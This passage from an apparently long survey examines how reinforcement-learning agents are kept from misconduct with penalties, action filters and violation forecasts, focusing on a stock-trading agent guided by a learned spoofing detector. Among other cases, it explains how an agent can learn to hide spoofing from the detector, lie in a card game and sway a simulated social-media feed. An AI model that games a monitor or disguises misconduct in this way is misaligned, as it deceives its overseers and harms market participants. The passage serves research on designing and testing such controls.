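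Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues proposed this method for self-driving cars in *Deep Constrained Q-learning* (2020). Their counterexample, which has the same structure as the trading one, shows that applying a filter only when the agent chooses an action can lead to a poor permitted policy. The most rewarding path earns 3 but passes through an unsafe state. An agent with ordinary Q-values starts down that path, is blocked by the filter and has to take a side branch that earns 1. With the restricted update, the agent takes a different, safe path from the start and earns 2.

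With one distracting branch, the restricted update needed 25% fewer samples to find the best policy than an unlimited penalty for entering an unsafe state did. With ten branches, it needed up to 90% fewer. The restricted update rules out unsafe states without the agent having to enter them.

The method requires the set of actions permitted in the next state. Byrd's detector could supply this, but its output also depends on past actions, so the update would have the same problem as the penalty.

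### Crediting the action the agent proposed

When a filter replaces the agent's chosen action, the designer must decide whether the update should credit the chosen action or the executed one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends the executed action, because otherwise the agent attributes outcomes to actions it never carried out. Krasowski and colleagues list several alternatives in their survey, including crediting the chosen action, with or without a penalty for the correction. With a mask, the designer doesn't face this decision, because the agent executes whatever it chooses.

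If the update credits the proposed action, the filter becomes part of the environment. When the trader proposes the prohibited sale, the filter makes the trader wait, and the sale's Q-value falls towards 0, which is what the trader received. The order's value then falls too.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that training with a safety filter can reach the best safe policy. The theorem requires a perfect filter, which stops every unsafe action and changes nothing else, and the filter must stay in place after training. In tests on two driving tasks with a simulated robot car, a filter that simulated the consequences of each action prevented every violation, and the final reward matched or exceeded that of two methods without a filter. A less reliable filter based on a learned safety score let some violations through,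 though fewer than either unfiltered method. A misconduct detector resembles the learned filter more than the perfect one.

A filter can also turn several unsafe proposals into the same safe action. They then all earn the same reward, so the agent has no reason to prefer the one closest to being safe. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this "action aliasing". A common remedy is a penalty proportional to the size of the correction. In earlier experiments they cite, this often worked better than a fixed penalty or none. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) also covers such penalties, and evaluates the agent with its filter still in place.

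### What remains when the detector is removed

The two-step example shows what might happen if a firm switched off the detector. In this table, the trader always takes the action with the highest Q-value and has stopped learning. All Q-values started at 0.

| Training method | Value of the deceptive order | With the detector | Without the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty, Θ = 0.9 | 2.25 | Sells honestly | Sells honestly |
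| Strict filter added after training | 22.5 | Places the order, earns nothing | Places the order, makes the prohibited sale |
| Strict filter from the first day | 0 | Sells honestly | Sells honestly |
| Maximum over permitted actions | 0 | Sells honestly | Sells honestly |

The penalty has the clearest advantage over a filter added later because the firm can train the trader in a simulator and then run it without a detector. With the filter, misconduct would start as soon as the detector failed. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) notes that, in general, a filter's guarantee covers only the filtered actions, so the filter has to stay in place. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also keeps the same filter during training and use, so that robots learn strategies that avoid unnecessary corrections.

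None of this lasts if the trader keeps learning from unpenalised profits. With α = 0.5, a trader trained with the penalty would need three attempts at the deceptive order to value it above the honest sale. Under epsilon-greedy selection with ε = 0.1, that would take about 60 episodes. A trader filtered from the first day would also need three attempts. With the restricted update, one attempt could be enough if the table still held the sale's original value of 25.

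Byrd does not report testing either kind of trader without its detector after training. The nearest evidence comes from a strategy game. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, trained agents to harvest resources while a mask removed many of the moves that the rules did not allow. The agents learned by adjusting their action probabilities directly, not by Q-learning. With the mask, they scored 40 on every map. Without it after training, they scored 33.5 on the smallest map and about 17 on the two largest. On those two maps, they attempted at least 150 invalid moves per game, and each game lasted at most 200 steps.

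The invalid moves in that game were useless, so the agents had no incentive to make them. Misconduct that pays could return more strongly.

Huang and Ontañón also tried penalties. On the smallest map, an agent penalised 0.01 per invalid move scored 40 and made almost no invalid moves. On larger maps, no penalised agent averaged a score above 1, because valid moves were so rare that the agents found barely any reward. On the largest map, a randomly chosen unit had a 1 in 288 chance of being valid. Byrd's trader has only six actions, so it is unlikely to have this problem.

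A different side effect may matter more for traders that use neural networks. In *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) proved that training without a mask can suppress an action in states where it is valid, because the network shares parameters across states. A penalty on cancelling deceptive orders might similarly discourage honest cancellations. A Q-table does not have this problem because it stores each Q-value separately.

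### Changing the detector, and evading it

A filter is easier to correct than a penalty. Suppose the detector wrongly gives the honest sale a score of 0.8. Under Byrd's penalty, the trader learns a value of 2 for that sale. After the designer repairs the detector, the trader has to relearn the value, which with α = 0.5 rises to 6, 8 and 9 over the next three sales. Under a filter, the stored value is already 10 if the trader has tried the sale often enough, so the repair takes effect at once. A designer can also add a filter to an agent someone else trained.

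The penalty is meant to give the trader a reason to lower its score, and it does, but honest trading is only one way to lower it. Suppose the trader can insert a harmless order before the prohibited sale, and this reduces Θ from 0.9 to 0.2. The penalised sale is now worth 20, the harmless order 18, and the deceptive order before it 16.2. Since honest trading is worth only 10, the trader learns to disguise its misconduct.

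A Q-learning trader behind a filter has no such incentive. Its Q-values do not depend on Θ, so it values an immediate sale at 25 and a delayed one at 22.5. It therefore tries to sell at once, and the filter blocks the sale. It has no incentive to become honest either. If the detector misses some variant of the strategy, the trader collects the full profit.

The restricted update solves the blocked-sale problem but brings back the incentive to hide. If the harmless order gets the sale past the filter, that order is worth 22.5 and the deceptive order 20.25, so the trader learns to use the harmless order as a disguise. Crediting the proposed action has the same effect. In both cases the trader learns where the filter will stop it, and it can use that knowledge to evade the filter as well as to avoid misconduct.

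## Learning a separate forecast of future violations

Penalties and filters both leave the agent with one Q-value for each action. An agent can instead learn both the usual Q-value for the task reward and a separate forecast of how many violations will follow the action. It combines the two only when it chooses an action. The forecast lets the agent avoid situations that lead to misconduct.

### From a filter to a forecast

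This method grew out of a rule-checking filter that Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues attached to a trained Pac-Man agent in their 2021 paper, *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Pac-Man eats food pellets in a maze and normally avoids two ghosts, but after eating a "power pellet" it can eat them for 200 points each. The researchers prohibited eating ghosts. Before each move, a theorem prover worked out which moves would break the written rules, and the filter removed them. If every move broke a rule, the filter chose the least bad one.

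Over 100 games, the agent's average score fell from 1,503.5 to 1,211.7, and the average number of ghosts it ate fell from 1.7 per game to zero. Those ghosts had been worth about 340 points per game, so the filter didn't reduce the score beyond the loss of prohibited points. But Pac-Man could still get trapped between two edible ghosts with no permitted move. In a version that protected only the blue ghost, the researchers read the violation reports, found four places where Pac-Man might be unable to comply, and added a rule to keep it away from those places.

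*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) aims to have the agent learn to foresee violations for itself. In its example, a self-driving car reaches a private road and only then finds out that it may not enter. It has to turn back, although a lawful route from the start would have been faster. *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) adds that if the road leading there is one-way, the car must break a rule, either by entering the private road or by driving the wrong way.

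### How the norm-guided agent works

After each action, Neufeld's norm-guided agent receives the task reward r and a violation signal v, which is 1 if the action broke a rule and 0 otherwise. (Neufeld writes violations as negative rewards, which comes to the same thing.) The agent updates Q(s, a) from the reward and the Q-value of a next action a′, in the same form as Sarsa. It updates a second number, V(s, a), from the violation signal in the same way:

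V(s, a) ← V(s, a) + α [ v + γ · V(s′, a′) − V(s, a) ]

The violation forecast V(s, a) is the expected discounted number of violations from taking action a in state s. The agent considers only the actions with the lowest V and takes the one with the highest Q, so no profit can outweigh a higher violation forecast.

The designer therefore has no penalty weight to tune. Neufeld proved that the size of the violation signal does not affect which policies are most compliant. Doubling the signal doubles every forecast, so their order stays the same.

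The forecast still depends on the discount factor γ. With γ = 0.9, a certain violation ten steps away counts as only 0.35 of a violation now, so the agent would prefer the certain later violation to a 40% chance of an immediate one. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* recommends setting γ to 1 for the violation forecast when episodes have a fixed end.

### The trader turns away one step earlier

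In the two-step example, the trader can sell honestly for 10 or place a deceptive order that leads to a prohibited sale for 25. Suppose it has already learned to spoof, and the designer then adds a violation forecast based on its current behavior. The prohibited sale has a forecast of 1. The order comes one step earlier, so its forecast is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The honest sale has a forecast of 0. The trader now sells honestly, even though the order has a Q-value of 22.5. A filter that flagged only the final sale would have let the trader place the order.

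But a forecast based on the agent's earlier behavior can be too pessimistic. The trader used to buy shares to spoof, so buying has a forecast of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Staying out of the market has a forecast of 0, so the trader stops buying, even though it would now sell the shares honestly.

The solution is to set a′ in both updates to the action the agent's new rule would choose. After the deceptive order, the trader would now wait, so the order's violation forecast and Q-value both fall to 0. The honest sale also has a forecast of 0, and the agent chooses it for its higher reward. Buying is worth 8 again, with no expected violations.

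Both updates need to use the same a′. If each used its own best action, the violation forecast would be based on the trader waiting, and the Q-value on it making the prohibited sale. The order would appear both harmless and worth 22.5, so the trader would place it, then wait and earn nothing, as it did with a strict filter added after training.

### What the forecast cost in Pac-Man

Neufeld tested the agent in a small maze with one ghost, using 9,000 training games and 1,000 test games. The agent gained 500 points for winning, lost 500 for losing, and gained 200 for eating the ghost, which was prohibited.

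| Agent | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| Ordinary Q-learning with the filter | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0 |
| Norm-guided | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| Norm-guided with the filter | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

The filter lowered scores much more here than in the larger maze. The ordinary agent lost more than 400 points with the filter, although ghosts had supplied only about 170 of its points. The norm-guided agent lost almost no points but still ate a ghost about once in seven games. Adding the filter to the norm-guided agent nearly eliminated the violations and gave the highest score of all. The remaining violation was an accident in which Pac-Man reached the power pellet and the ghost at the same moment.

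Neufeld also tried using a weighted sum of the two forecasts, and the agent learned the same policy in this maze. The choice of rule could matter in an environment where compliance and reward are harder to reconcile.

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* reports a similarly small loss of reward for a simulated taxi subject to three traffic rules. The taxi broke no rules and earned 77 of the 79 points it could have earned lawfully. In a variant where waiting carried no penalty, it delayed its trip until evening, when an exception for late customers let it drive faster. This was lawful, but presumably not the purpose of the exception.

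A yes-or-no signal is not enough when every action breaks a rule. In Neufeld's 2024 paper, a travelling merchant must not enter dangerous areas, but if bandits attack it there, it must give up its goods instead of fighting. The original agent could not always distinguish the worse of two violations, so Neufeld replaced the signal with a count of the rules each action breaks.

### Strategy masking

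*Strategy Masking* (Keane, Keyser and Kedziora, 2025) splits the reward into any number of components and learns a Q-value for each. To choose an action, the agent multiplies each component's Q-value by a weight and adds up the results. The list of weights is the "mask". A weight of 0 makes the agent ignore a component, and a negative weight makes it avoid the behaviour the component measures.

If the weights stay the same during training and use, the total converges to the Q-value that an ordinary agent would learn from the weighted reward. A negative weight on violations is then equivalent to a penalty. Keeping the components separate lets the designer inspect them and change the weights later without retraining.

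Keane and colleagues tested this on lying in Coup, a card game in which players hide their cards and may claim ones they do not hold. A rival can challenge the claim, and whoever is wrong loses a card. The agent received a reward of 10 for winning and 1 each for a successful lie, a successful challenge and provoking a mistaken challenge. During training, only the reward for winning had a non-zero weight. They then varied the weight on lying from −5 to 5 and simulated 5,000 games at each setting.

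With negative weights, lies fell to nearly zero and the win rate hardly changed. With a weight of 1, up to 70% of the agent's actions were lies, and it won less often as the weight increased. The pattern was similar when the researchers selected harder opponents for each version.

Keane and colleagues suggest that lying helped the agent in only a few situations, so it could stop lying with little loss in performance. Spoofing was far more valuable to Byrd's trader, so the Coup result does not show that suppressing spoofing would have as small an effect on the trader's performance.

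Changing the weights after training also brings back the problem of old habits. Suppose the trader learned with a weight of 0 on violations. Buying then has a Q-value of −1 + 0.9 × 22.5 = 19.25 for profit and a violation forecast of 0.81. If the designer now subtracts λ times the forecast, the trader avoids the deceptive order once λ exceeds about 13.9, but it stops buying shares once λ exceeds about 23.8. Keane and colleagues trained the agent in this experiment with a weight of 0 on violations, and their convergence proof does not cover components that had a weight of 0 in training.

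### Weighing norms that conflict

Giving avoidance of violations strict priority over reward can make an agent useless. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose highest priority is to avoid collisions. Every trip carries some risk, so if the garage is perfectly safe, the car never leaves it. Strictly ranking several norms causes the same problem, because the agent will sacrifice everything ranked lower for a tiny improvement on the top norm.

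*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* proposes a tolerance margin as one remedy. Suppose three actions have violation forecasts of 0, 0.2 and 1, and Q-values of 10, 15 and 20. The strict rule picks the first action. With a margin of 0.3, the agent also considers the second and picks it for its higher Q-value.

Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler went back to subtracting a penalty for each norm from a single reward, partly because standard software for deep reinforcement learning does not support several objectives. An earlier method calculated the penalties exactly but needed up to 256 GB of memory for two norms in a small environment. They instead tried 100 combinations of penalties for each set of norms, trained five agents with each combination, and rated the resulting behaviour by

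average score / highest possible score + Σᵢ b^w(i) × (1 − violationsᵢ / most possible violationsᵢ)

where w(i) is the priority of norm i. With b = 10 and priorities of 2 and 1, the norms have weights of 100 and 10, so a one-point improvement in compliance with the more important norm is worth ten points on the other. A larger b brings the rating closer to a strict ranking. In one test, raising b improved compliance with the more important norm only slightly and made compliance with the other much worse.

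When the only norm was not to eat ghosts, a deep Q-network reduced the number eaten from 3.71 per game to 0.009. Its score fell from 1,490 to 869, but about 742 of the original points had come from eating ghosts, so its score from permitted actions rose.

The researchers then added a higher-priority norm that Pac-Man must eat a ghost before its score reaches 100. The best compromise is to eat exactly one ghost. An agent trained with proximal policy optimisation, which adjusts action probabilities directly, won 82% of its games, ate an average of 1.03 ghosts per game and broke the higher-priority norm in under 4% of games. The deep Q-network won 18% and broke that norm in 41%. Both used the same penalties, so the performance lost to compliance depended heavily on the learning algorithm.

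### When a learned detector supplies the violations

These systems identify violations from written rules or from reward components that the designer already knows how to measure. The Coup software has access to every player's cards, so it can detect each lie with certainty. None of these experiments used a learned misconduct detector to identify violations.

The designer could replace v with the detector's score Θ, but false alarms would add to the forecast. If the detector gave the honest sale a score of 0.1, the strict rule would keep the trader out of the market, as a very large penalty weight would. A tolerance margin of 0.2 would let it trade honestly in this example.

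Over a longer period, small scores on honest sales add up. With no discounting, 50 honest sales scored at 0.1 each give a forecast of 5, the same as five certain violations. Counting only scores above a threshold would help if false alarms were rare. At the false-alarm rate Byrd measured in testing, about one in 14,000, 50 checks would add only about 0.004 to the forecast.

Conversely, if the detector misses a version of the prohibited strategy, the violation forecast for that version is 0, and the agent chooses by reward alone. It will therefore prefer the undetected misconduct that earns the most reward. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler warn that errors in recognising the relevant facts would cause both missed and unwarranted punishments, which could slow learning and lead to worse policies.

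A detector that scores sequences also makes violations harder to count. A false bid stays in Byrd's window for twenty actions, so adding up the score after every action could count one manipulation many times. Counting only the moments when the score rises above a threshold would avoid this, but nonstop spoofing might then be counted as a single violation.

Like Byrd's penalty, the forecast would depend on history that is missing from the trader's state. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler solve this for written norms by giving the agent a short record of its progress towards breaking each one, such as whether it has eaten a ghost. A neural detector doesn't come with such a record, but a recurrent one keeps an internal summary of past actions, which the designer could add to the agent's input.

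A designer could also use the learned model only to extract facts. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* suggests that a classifier or a large language model could extract them from images or text, and written rules could then determine whether a violation occurred. This makes it easier to see why the system flagged an action. This approach would not be enough for spoofing, because the most important fact is whether the trader intended to cancel the order.

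## Profit without spoofing in a simulated stock market

A method that stops a trader from spoofing will lower its profit even if the method works perfectly, because spoofing pays. The size of the drop therefore does not show what the method costs. The drop has two parts:

unguided reward − guided reward = (unguided reward − legitimate performance) + (legitimate performance − guided reward)

The first part is the gain that only misconduct could bring, which a good method removes. The second is reward that the agent could have earned honestly but didn't, and only this part counts against the method.

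In the running example, the unguided trader earns 25 and the legitimate performance is 10. If a penalty makes the trader sell honestly, it earns 10, and the whole drop of 15 is profit that came from misconduct. The second part of the drop is the legitimate performance minus what the penalized trader earns. If false alarms keep the trader out of the market, it earns 0 and this part is 10. If it earns 17, this part is −7, and some misconduct must remain because no honest trader could earn that much.

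To measure the second part, a researcher needs to know the reward of the best policy that follows the rules. Researchers can calculate this in a small simulation, such as the simulated taxi with its traffic rules, but nobody has done so for Byrd's stock market. The reward of any honest trader built there gives only a lower limit on what the best honest policy could earn.

### The market and the agent's choices

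Byrd ran the learning agents in the simulated market that had produced the detector's training data, with 1,000 slower traders and ten fast ones that predict prices from the waiting orders. Each learning agent's messages reached the exchange in 33 nanoseconds, while the fast traders' messages took 21 to 399 microseconds, so the agent could react before any of them.

To test whether spoofing was profitable in this market, Byrd first ran the hand-written spoofer for 960 simulated days with different settings, and for 200 days in its honest mode. Spoofing was profitable across the settings. Larger false orders hurt the fast traders more, up to a limit, but the distance of the false bids from the best price made no difference. The slower traders gained a little, presumably because the fast traders normally profit at their expense.

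The learning agent's state consists of seven yes-or-no facts:

- whether it holds shares
- whether it bought them at a good price
- whether shares are cheap now
- whether selling would reach its profit target
- whether selling would exceed its maximum loss
- whether it has unfilled orders
- whether the market has moved since it placed them

The agent can take six actions: buy at the going price, bid slightly below it, sell everything, cancel all its orders, cancel and replace its bids, or do nothing. There are at most 128 states, so its Q-table is very small, with at most 768 values. The agent trades a fixed quantity of stock, so it can't raise its profit just by building a bigger position.

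Byrd ran the two hand-written, fixed-policy traders from the detector's tests to find out what was possible with these states and actions. The honest trader, which buys when shares are cheap and sells when it reaches its profit target, averaged $517 a day over 100 days, while the spoofing trader averaged $48,627.

### Learning with and without the means to spoof

The first learning agent had only three of the six actions: buying at the going price, selling, and doing nothing. It could not cancel orders or place low bids. Each agent trained for ten market days and then traded for ten more. Byrd repeated this ten times for a total of 100 days of results for each version.

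The restricted agent averaged between $382 and $482 a day with epsilon-greedy selection, depending on how its exploration declined. It averaged $405 with Boltzmann selection and rescaled rewards. Byrd used the Boltzmann setup for all later agents because it settled on a policy in fewer days and seldom lost much. It lost money on 5% of days, with an average loss of $195 on those days. Its detector score was nearly zero.

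The second agent had all six actions and the same reward. Nobody showed it how to spoof, but its average detector score was 0.755 and its profits were of the same order as those of the hand-written spoofers. Its earnings depended on the size of its low bids, averaging $23,644 a day with bids for 750 shares, $120,997 with 1,500 and $61,764 with 2,500. At four of the six sizes Byrd tried, it earned more than the original hand-written spoofer's $88,985.

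This agent also had rare but catastrophic losses. Byrd suspects these happened when another trader filled the false bids, leaving the agent with unwanted shares.

### What the guided agents earned

Byrd then trained two agents with all six actions and the detector, one with the penalty in its reward and the other with action reranking. The table gives average daily results. The last two columns cover the ten fast traders, with the one nearest the exchange listed separately.

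| Trader | Detector score | Profit | Each of nine fast traders | The fastest trader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest fixed policy | 0.000 | $517 | −$1,654 | $1,985 |
| Restricted Q-learning | 0.000 | $405 | −$1,776 | $2,123 |
| Spoofing fixed policy | 0.842 | $48,627 | −$158,853 | −$14,827 |
| Unrestricted Q-learning | 0.755 | $61,764 | −$756,587 | −$214,718 |
| Action reranking | 0.043 | $21,871 | −$83,964 | −$12,070 |
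| Reward shaping | 0.072 | $19,987 | −$86,130 | −$10,882 |

The penalty and reranking both cut the detector score by at least 90% and got rid of the catastrophic losses. The nine fast traders still lost heavily, but about 89% less than against the unrestricted agent. Reranking did slightly better than the penalty on both profit and score. This is weak evidence that reranking is better, since each method had ten training runs and there was no reported test of the difference.

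In this table, the guided agents earned 32% to 35% as much profit as the unrestricted agent. But the unrestricted agent's $61,764 is its profit for bids of 2,500 shares only, while the score of 0.755 beside it is an average over all six bid sizes. The guided agents earned only 17% to 18% of what the unrestricted agent earned at its most profitable bid size. Byrd does not say which sizes the guided agents' averages cover, so it is unclear which comparison is fair.

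Both percentages include lost spoofing profit, so neither measures how much honest profit the methods cost. If the best honest policy earned only $517, the second part of the drop, the loss in honest profit, would be about −$21,000 for the reranked agent, and most of that agent's profit would have to come from misconduct. If the best honest policy earned $30,000, the method would have cost the agent about $8,000 a day in honest profit. Byrd's experiment does not rule out either case.

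### Did they stop spoofing?

Byrd concludes that the guided agents earned high profits "without learning to spoof". The evidence is their low score from the same detector that guided them. Training with the penalty favours behaviour that scores low at the moment of a profitable sale, and reranking favours low-scoring actions directly. The score would probably have fallen whether the agents gave up spoofing or switched to a form that the detector does not recognise.

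*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) provides an extreme example of this. Its simulator has gates, which reject certain orders before they reach the market, and detectors, which look for suspicious patterns afterwards. One gate caps a trader's waiting orders on one side at twice the usual depth of the market, and one detector raises an alert at three times that depth. With the gate on, this alert can never go off, whatever the trader intends and however good the detector is. Byrd's guidance is softer than a gate and doesn't guarantee a low score, but a low score is still weak evidence.

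The score also doesn't account for most of the reranked agent's profit. If spoofing scores 0.842 on average, as it did under the fixed spoofing policy, and honest trading scores 0, then the agent's score of 0.043 would mean that it spoofed about 5% of the time. A trader that followed the spoofing policy 5% of the time and the honest policy otherwise would earn roughly $3,000 a day. The reranked agent earned seven times as much. Profit need not be proportional to the score, but a gap this large suggests that the agent had another source of income.

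That income could be legitimate. Neither honest benchmark places bids below the going price, because the restricted agent has no such action and the honest fixed policy doesn't use it. But it is ordinary to bid low in the hope of buying for less, and to cancel the bid if no seller accepts it. Byrd predicted that the guided agents would earn more than the restricted one because they had more actions available. On this reading, legitimate trading can earn at least $20,000, and the $517 only shows that the honest policy was poor.

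The income could also come from manipulation that the detector misses. The guided agents earned about forty times as much as the honest policy, and their effect on other traders looks like spoofing on a smaller scale. The fastest trader gained about $2,000 a day in the honest market but lost $11,000 to $12,000 against the guided agents. The 500 traders who trade on their own valuation went from losing $30 each to gaining more than $220. Each group gained or lost money as it did under the fixed spoofing policy, but the amounts were 41% to 81% as large.

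This is suggestive but not conclusive. The fast traders react to any waiting bid, so a large honest bid could also mislead them. Their losses show that they predicted prices badly while the agent was trading, which an agent can cause using only orders it is willing to have filled.

The fast traders' losses show that the agent's profit is a poor measure of its effect on the market. The profits and losses in Byrd's results sum to almost zero if each figure is an average per trader. The ten fast traders together therefore lost about $768,000 a day against the reranked agent, which gained less than $22,000. Nearly all the rest went to the slower traders.

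Byrd acknowledges much of this, equating spoofing with a high detector score and warning that guidance can only inhibit behaviour the detector recognises, so making detectors robust should be a high priority. The conclusion is correct under that definition, but much less certain under the legal definition of spoofing.

### Experiments that could settle it

Byrd's simulator records every order, so the simplest check is to count how often a guided agent sold its shares while its own bids were standing and then cancelled those bids. An agent that trades a fixed quantity has little honest reason to bid for more shares when it already holds shares. If the count were close to zero, the case for hidden spoofing would be very weak.

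A cleverer check for spoofing is whether the agent expects to do better if nobody fills its order. García Arenas (2025), in *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges*, applies this check to a market maker that places a large misleading order on one side of the market to help it trade on the other. Sometimes the market maker would prefer a fill, because it can then resell quickly at a profit. García Arenas counts that as manipulation but not as spoofing.

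The preference test suits a learning agent because it needs no evidence about the agent's thoughts, and it is close to the legal idea of an intent to cancel. For Byrd's agent, a researcher could pause the simulation while a low bid is standing, run it forward once with the bid filled and once without, and compare the profits over many repetitions. Using the Q-table instead would be less reliable, because the state records whether the agent holds shares but not how many. The unrestricted agent's catastrophic losses suggest that it was better off with its bids unfilled, if Byrd is right that the losses came when others filled them.

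Nandi and colleagues run the same strategy twice on the same underlying price path, once with prices that respond to waiting orders and once with prices that don't. The difference in final wealth is what the strategy gains from the response. The equivalent test in Byrd's market would be to hide the agent's bids from the ten fast traders. If a guided agent still earned about $20,000, it could not be making its money by misleading them.

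A collapse in profit would not prove manipulation, however, because honest traders also benefit when others react to their orders. In one of the settings that Nandi and colleagues fitted to real data, a patient but legitimate market maker gained more from the price response, on average, than any of the manipulative strategies their search had found. The test can show that an agent is not manipulating the market, but the preference test is also needed to show that it is.

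A better benchmark would help most in judging whether guidance reduces legitimate performance. Byrd could train an agent with all six actions but prevent it from having bids in the market while it holds shares. It could still bid low, wait and cancel, but it couldn't use false demand to raise the price of shares it was about to sell. This rule would be useless against spoofers in general, but it should be enough for this agent, which never posts an offer to sell. If the agent earned around $20,000, the guided agents' profits could plausibly be honest, and there would be little sign that guidance had reduced their legitimate performance. If it earned $500, an honest explanation for those profits would be much less plausible.

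### How much depends on the simulated traders

Byrd's agent made its money from ten traders that Byrd had programmed to trust the waiting orders. Nandi and colleagues tested a manipulative strategy in the same open-source simulator with its standard population of 1,116 traders, which includes market makers and traders who follow trends. Every minute, an agent posted orders on one side of the market, traded on the other side two seconds later, and cancelled any posted orders that had not been filled. They detected no gain across 100 runs, though the test would have missed a gain below about two cents per share.

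In a separate check, the posted orders moved the price, but orders six times the usual depth moved it no further than orders equal to that depth. In a market like this, the large bids that earned Byrd's agent $60,000 to $120,000 a day would probably earn much less.

The incentive to manipulate is not limited to that simulation, though, as García Arenas shows with a mathematical model and data from Nasdaq. The market maker in the model earns money from the gap between buying and selling prices, and dislikes holding a large position. It can place a small or large order on either side, trade immediately, or do nothing, and none of these actions is manipulative by itself.

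García Arenas proves that, if the chances of an order being filled meet certain conditions, the best policy manipulates the market for a range of attitudes to risk. The result covers any algorithm that finds the best policy, including Q-learning, regardless of how the algorithm explores or what its designer intended. Manipulation is worthwhile more often for traders who are more willing to hold a large position, because the main danger is that someone fills the misleading order.

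In data from April 2023, an offer to sell Apple shares at the best price had a 10.5% chance of being filled within a second when sell orders dominated the market and a 19.1% chance when buy orders did, which is why a misleading buy order can help a seller. García Arenas found that in all six stocks studied, an algorithm would learn to manipulate the market for some range of risk attitudes. The model assumes that a large order usually tilts the balance, and the estimates describe how traders behaved before any such algorithm arrived. If traders learned to ignore large orders, the advantage would shrink.

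### Learning traders that manipulate without spoofing

A spoofing detector would not catch several other strategies that learning traders have found since. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) gave a trading agent control of a language model that wrote posts for a simulated social media feed. The agent chose how positive each post should be, and another trader bought and sold according to the feed's sentiment. The agent's only goal was to increase the value of its portfolio, and it had no information about what the posts were for.

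The agent's average daily profit across nine stocks rose by 50%, from about $533 without posts to about $803 with them. Byrd takes this as evidence that the agent learned to sway the other trader. The evidence is weaker than the percentage suggests, because profit fell for two of the nine stocks, and results varied so much from day to day that the increase is only about 1.4 standard errors if the 180 trials in each condition are treated as independent. A control agent that posted at random would have helped show whether the choice of mood mattered. Byrd suggests using normative reinforcement learning to control the timing and content of the posts, but did not test it. The detector would need the posts as input as well as the orders.

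Traders can also manipulate prices with genuine trades. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, used a simulated market in which a large trade moves the price only slightly more than a small one. A trader can exploit this by buying a little at a time, which pushes the price up at every step, and then selling everything at once. Their agent learned this pattern from 500 practice episodes of 21 steps each, with no model of how trades affect prices.

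At medium volatility, the agent made a small but statistically significant profit in 1,000 test runs. A rival method that knew the correct equations, but had to estimate their parameters from the same amount of data, lost money on average. At high volatility, no method made a reliable profit. At low volatility, the rival method did better than the agent, provided it had ten times as much data.

The set-up helped steer the agent toward buying first and selling last, because its reward went up when it bought and it had to end each episode without any shares. When Tsaknaki and colleagues reversed the sign of the price term in the reward, the agent sold first instead. The experiment shows that an agent can learn profitable manipulation from little data, but it is weaker evidence that an agent would find the pattern from profit alone. The researchers name safe reinforcement learning and explicit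 constraints against manipulation as future work.

Several agents can also manipulate a price together. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes experiments by Goldstein, Winston Dou and Yan Ji in which Q-learning traders receive news about an asset's value. Traders using a more advanced version of Q-learning, which can plan ahead, respond to good news by pushing the price above the asset's true value, then sell as it falls. They profit at the expense of traders who follow price trends, and they do this without communicating or being programmed to cooperate.

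This scheme is harder for a detector to catch than spoofing because it doesn't depend on cancelled orders, and one trader's record may contain only part of the pattern. Goldstein argues that regulators may have to stop relying on proof of communication or intent when the traders are algorithms.

Goldstein's further claim, that such experiments carry over well to real markets because an algorithm does not behave differently in a laboratory, is too optimistic. A simulated market differs from a real one, and market conditions can change what an algorithm does. In the same research programme, simpler Q-learning traders colluded when the market was very noisy or very quiet, but not in between.

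### Byrd's proposals and what controls cost

Byrd recommends that firms guide their agents with an ensemble of detectors, each for a different kind of misconduct. Regulators could recommend or require this as a good-faith effort to prevent accidental violations. Simulated markets, in which other traders can react to the agent, could help develop the individual detectors.

An ensemble of detectors would cover more kinds of misconduct, and a firm could keep one detector out of training and use it only to check the result. But each added detector also adds false alarms. Nandi and colleagues tested three detectors on a set of manipulative strategies and on legitimate traders. One of them, a small trained classifier, caught all the manipulative sessions, though it had trained on strategies of the same family. It also flagged 15 of 100 sessions by a large, honest market maker. Together, the three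 detectors caught no additional manipulative sessions and raised the number of false alarms to 23.

Nandi and colleagues also measured how much controls hindered two of Anthropic's language models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, in legitimate trading tasks. The only alerts came from orders that would trade against the model's own waiting orders, and the gates automatically reject such orders. With the strictest gate in this test, Sonnet's alerts therefore fell from 12 in 60 market-making sessions to none, but it completed about 15% less two-sided trading. Only 16 of the gate's 89 rejections were for orders that would trade against Sonnet's own, while 63 were for quoting at too many different prices, which had not caused any alerts.

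A one-sentence reminder about proper conduct worked better for Sonnet. It reduced the share of sessions with an alert by 11 percentage points, with no detectable loss of trading. Haiku had hardly any alerts to begin with, and the same reminder reduced its trading by about a fifth, with no detectable benefit.

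## Text-game agents with moral classifiers

In Byrd's experiment, the same detector guided the agents and measured how much they spoofed. Most text-game experiments avoid this problem by measuring misconduct with human labels of the games' actions, which are separate from the classifier that guides the agents. In a text game, the player reads a description of a scene and types a command such as "take lamp". Some games reward bad behaviour and others don't, which affects how much task reward an agent loses when a classifier restrains it.

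### Three small worlds

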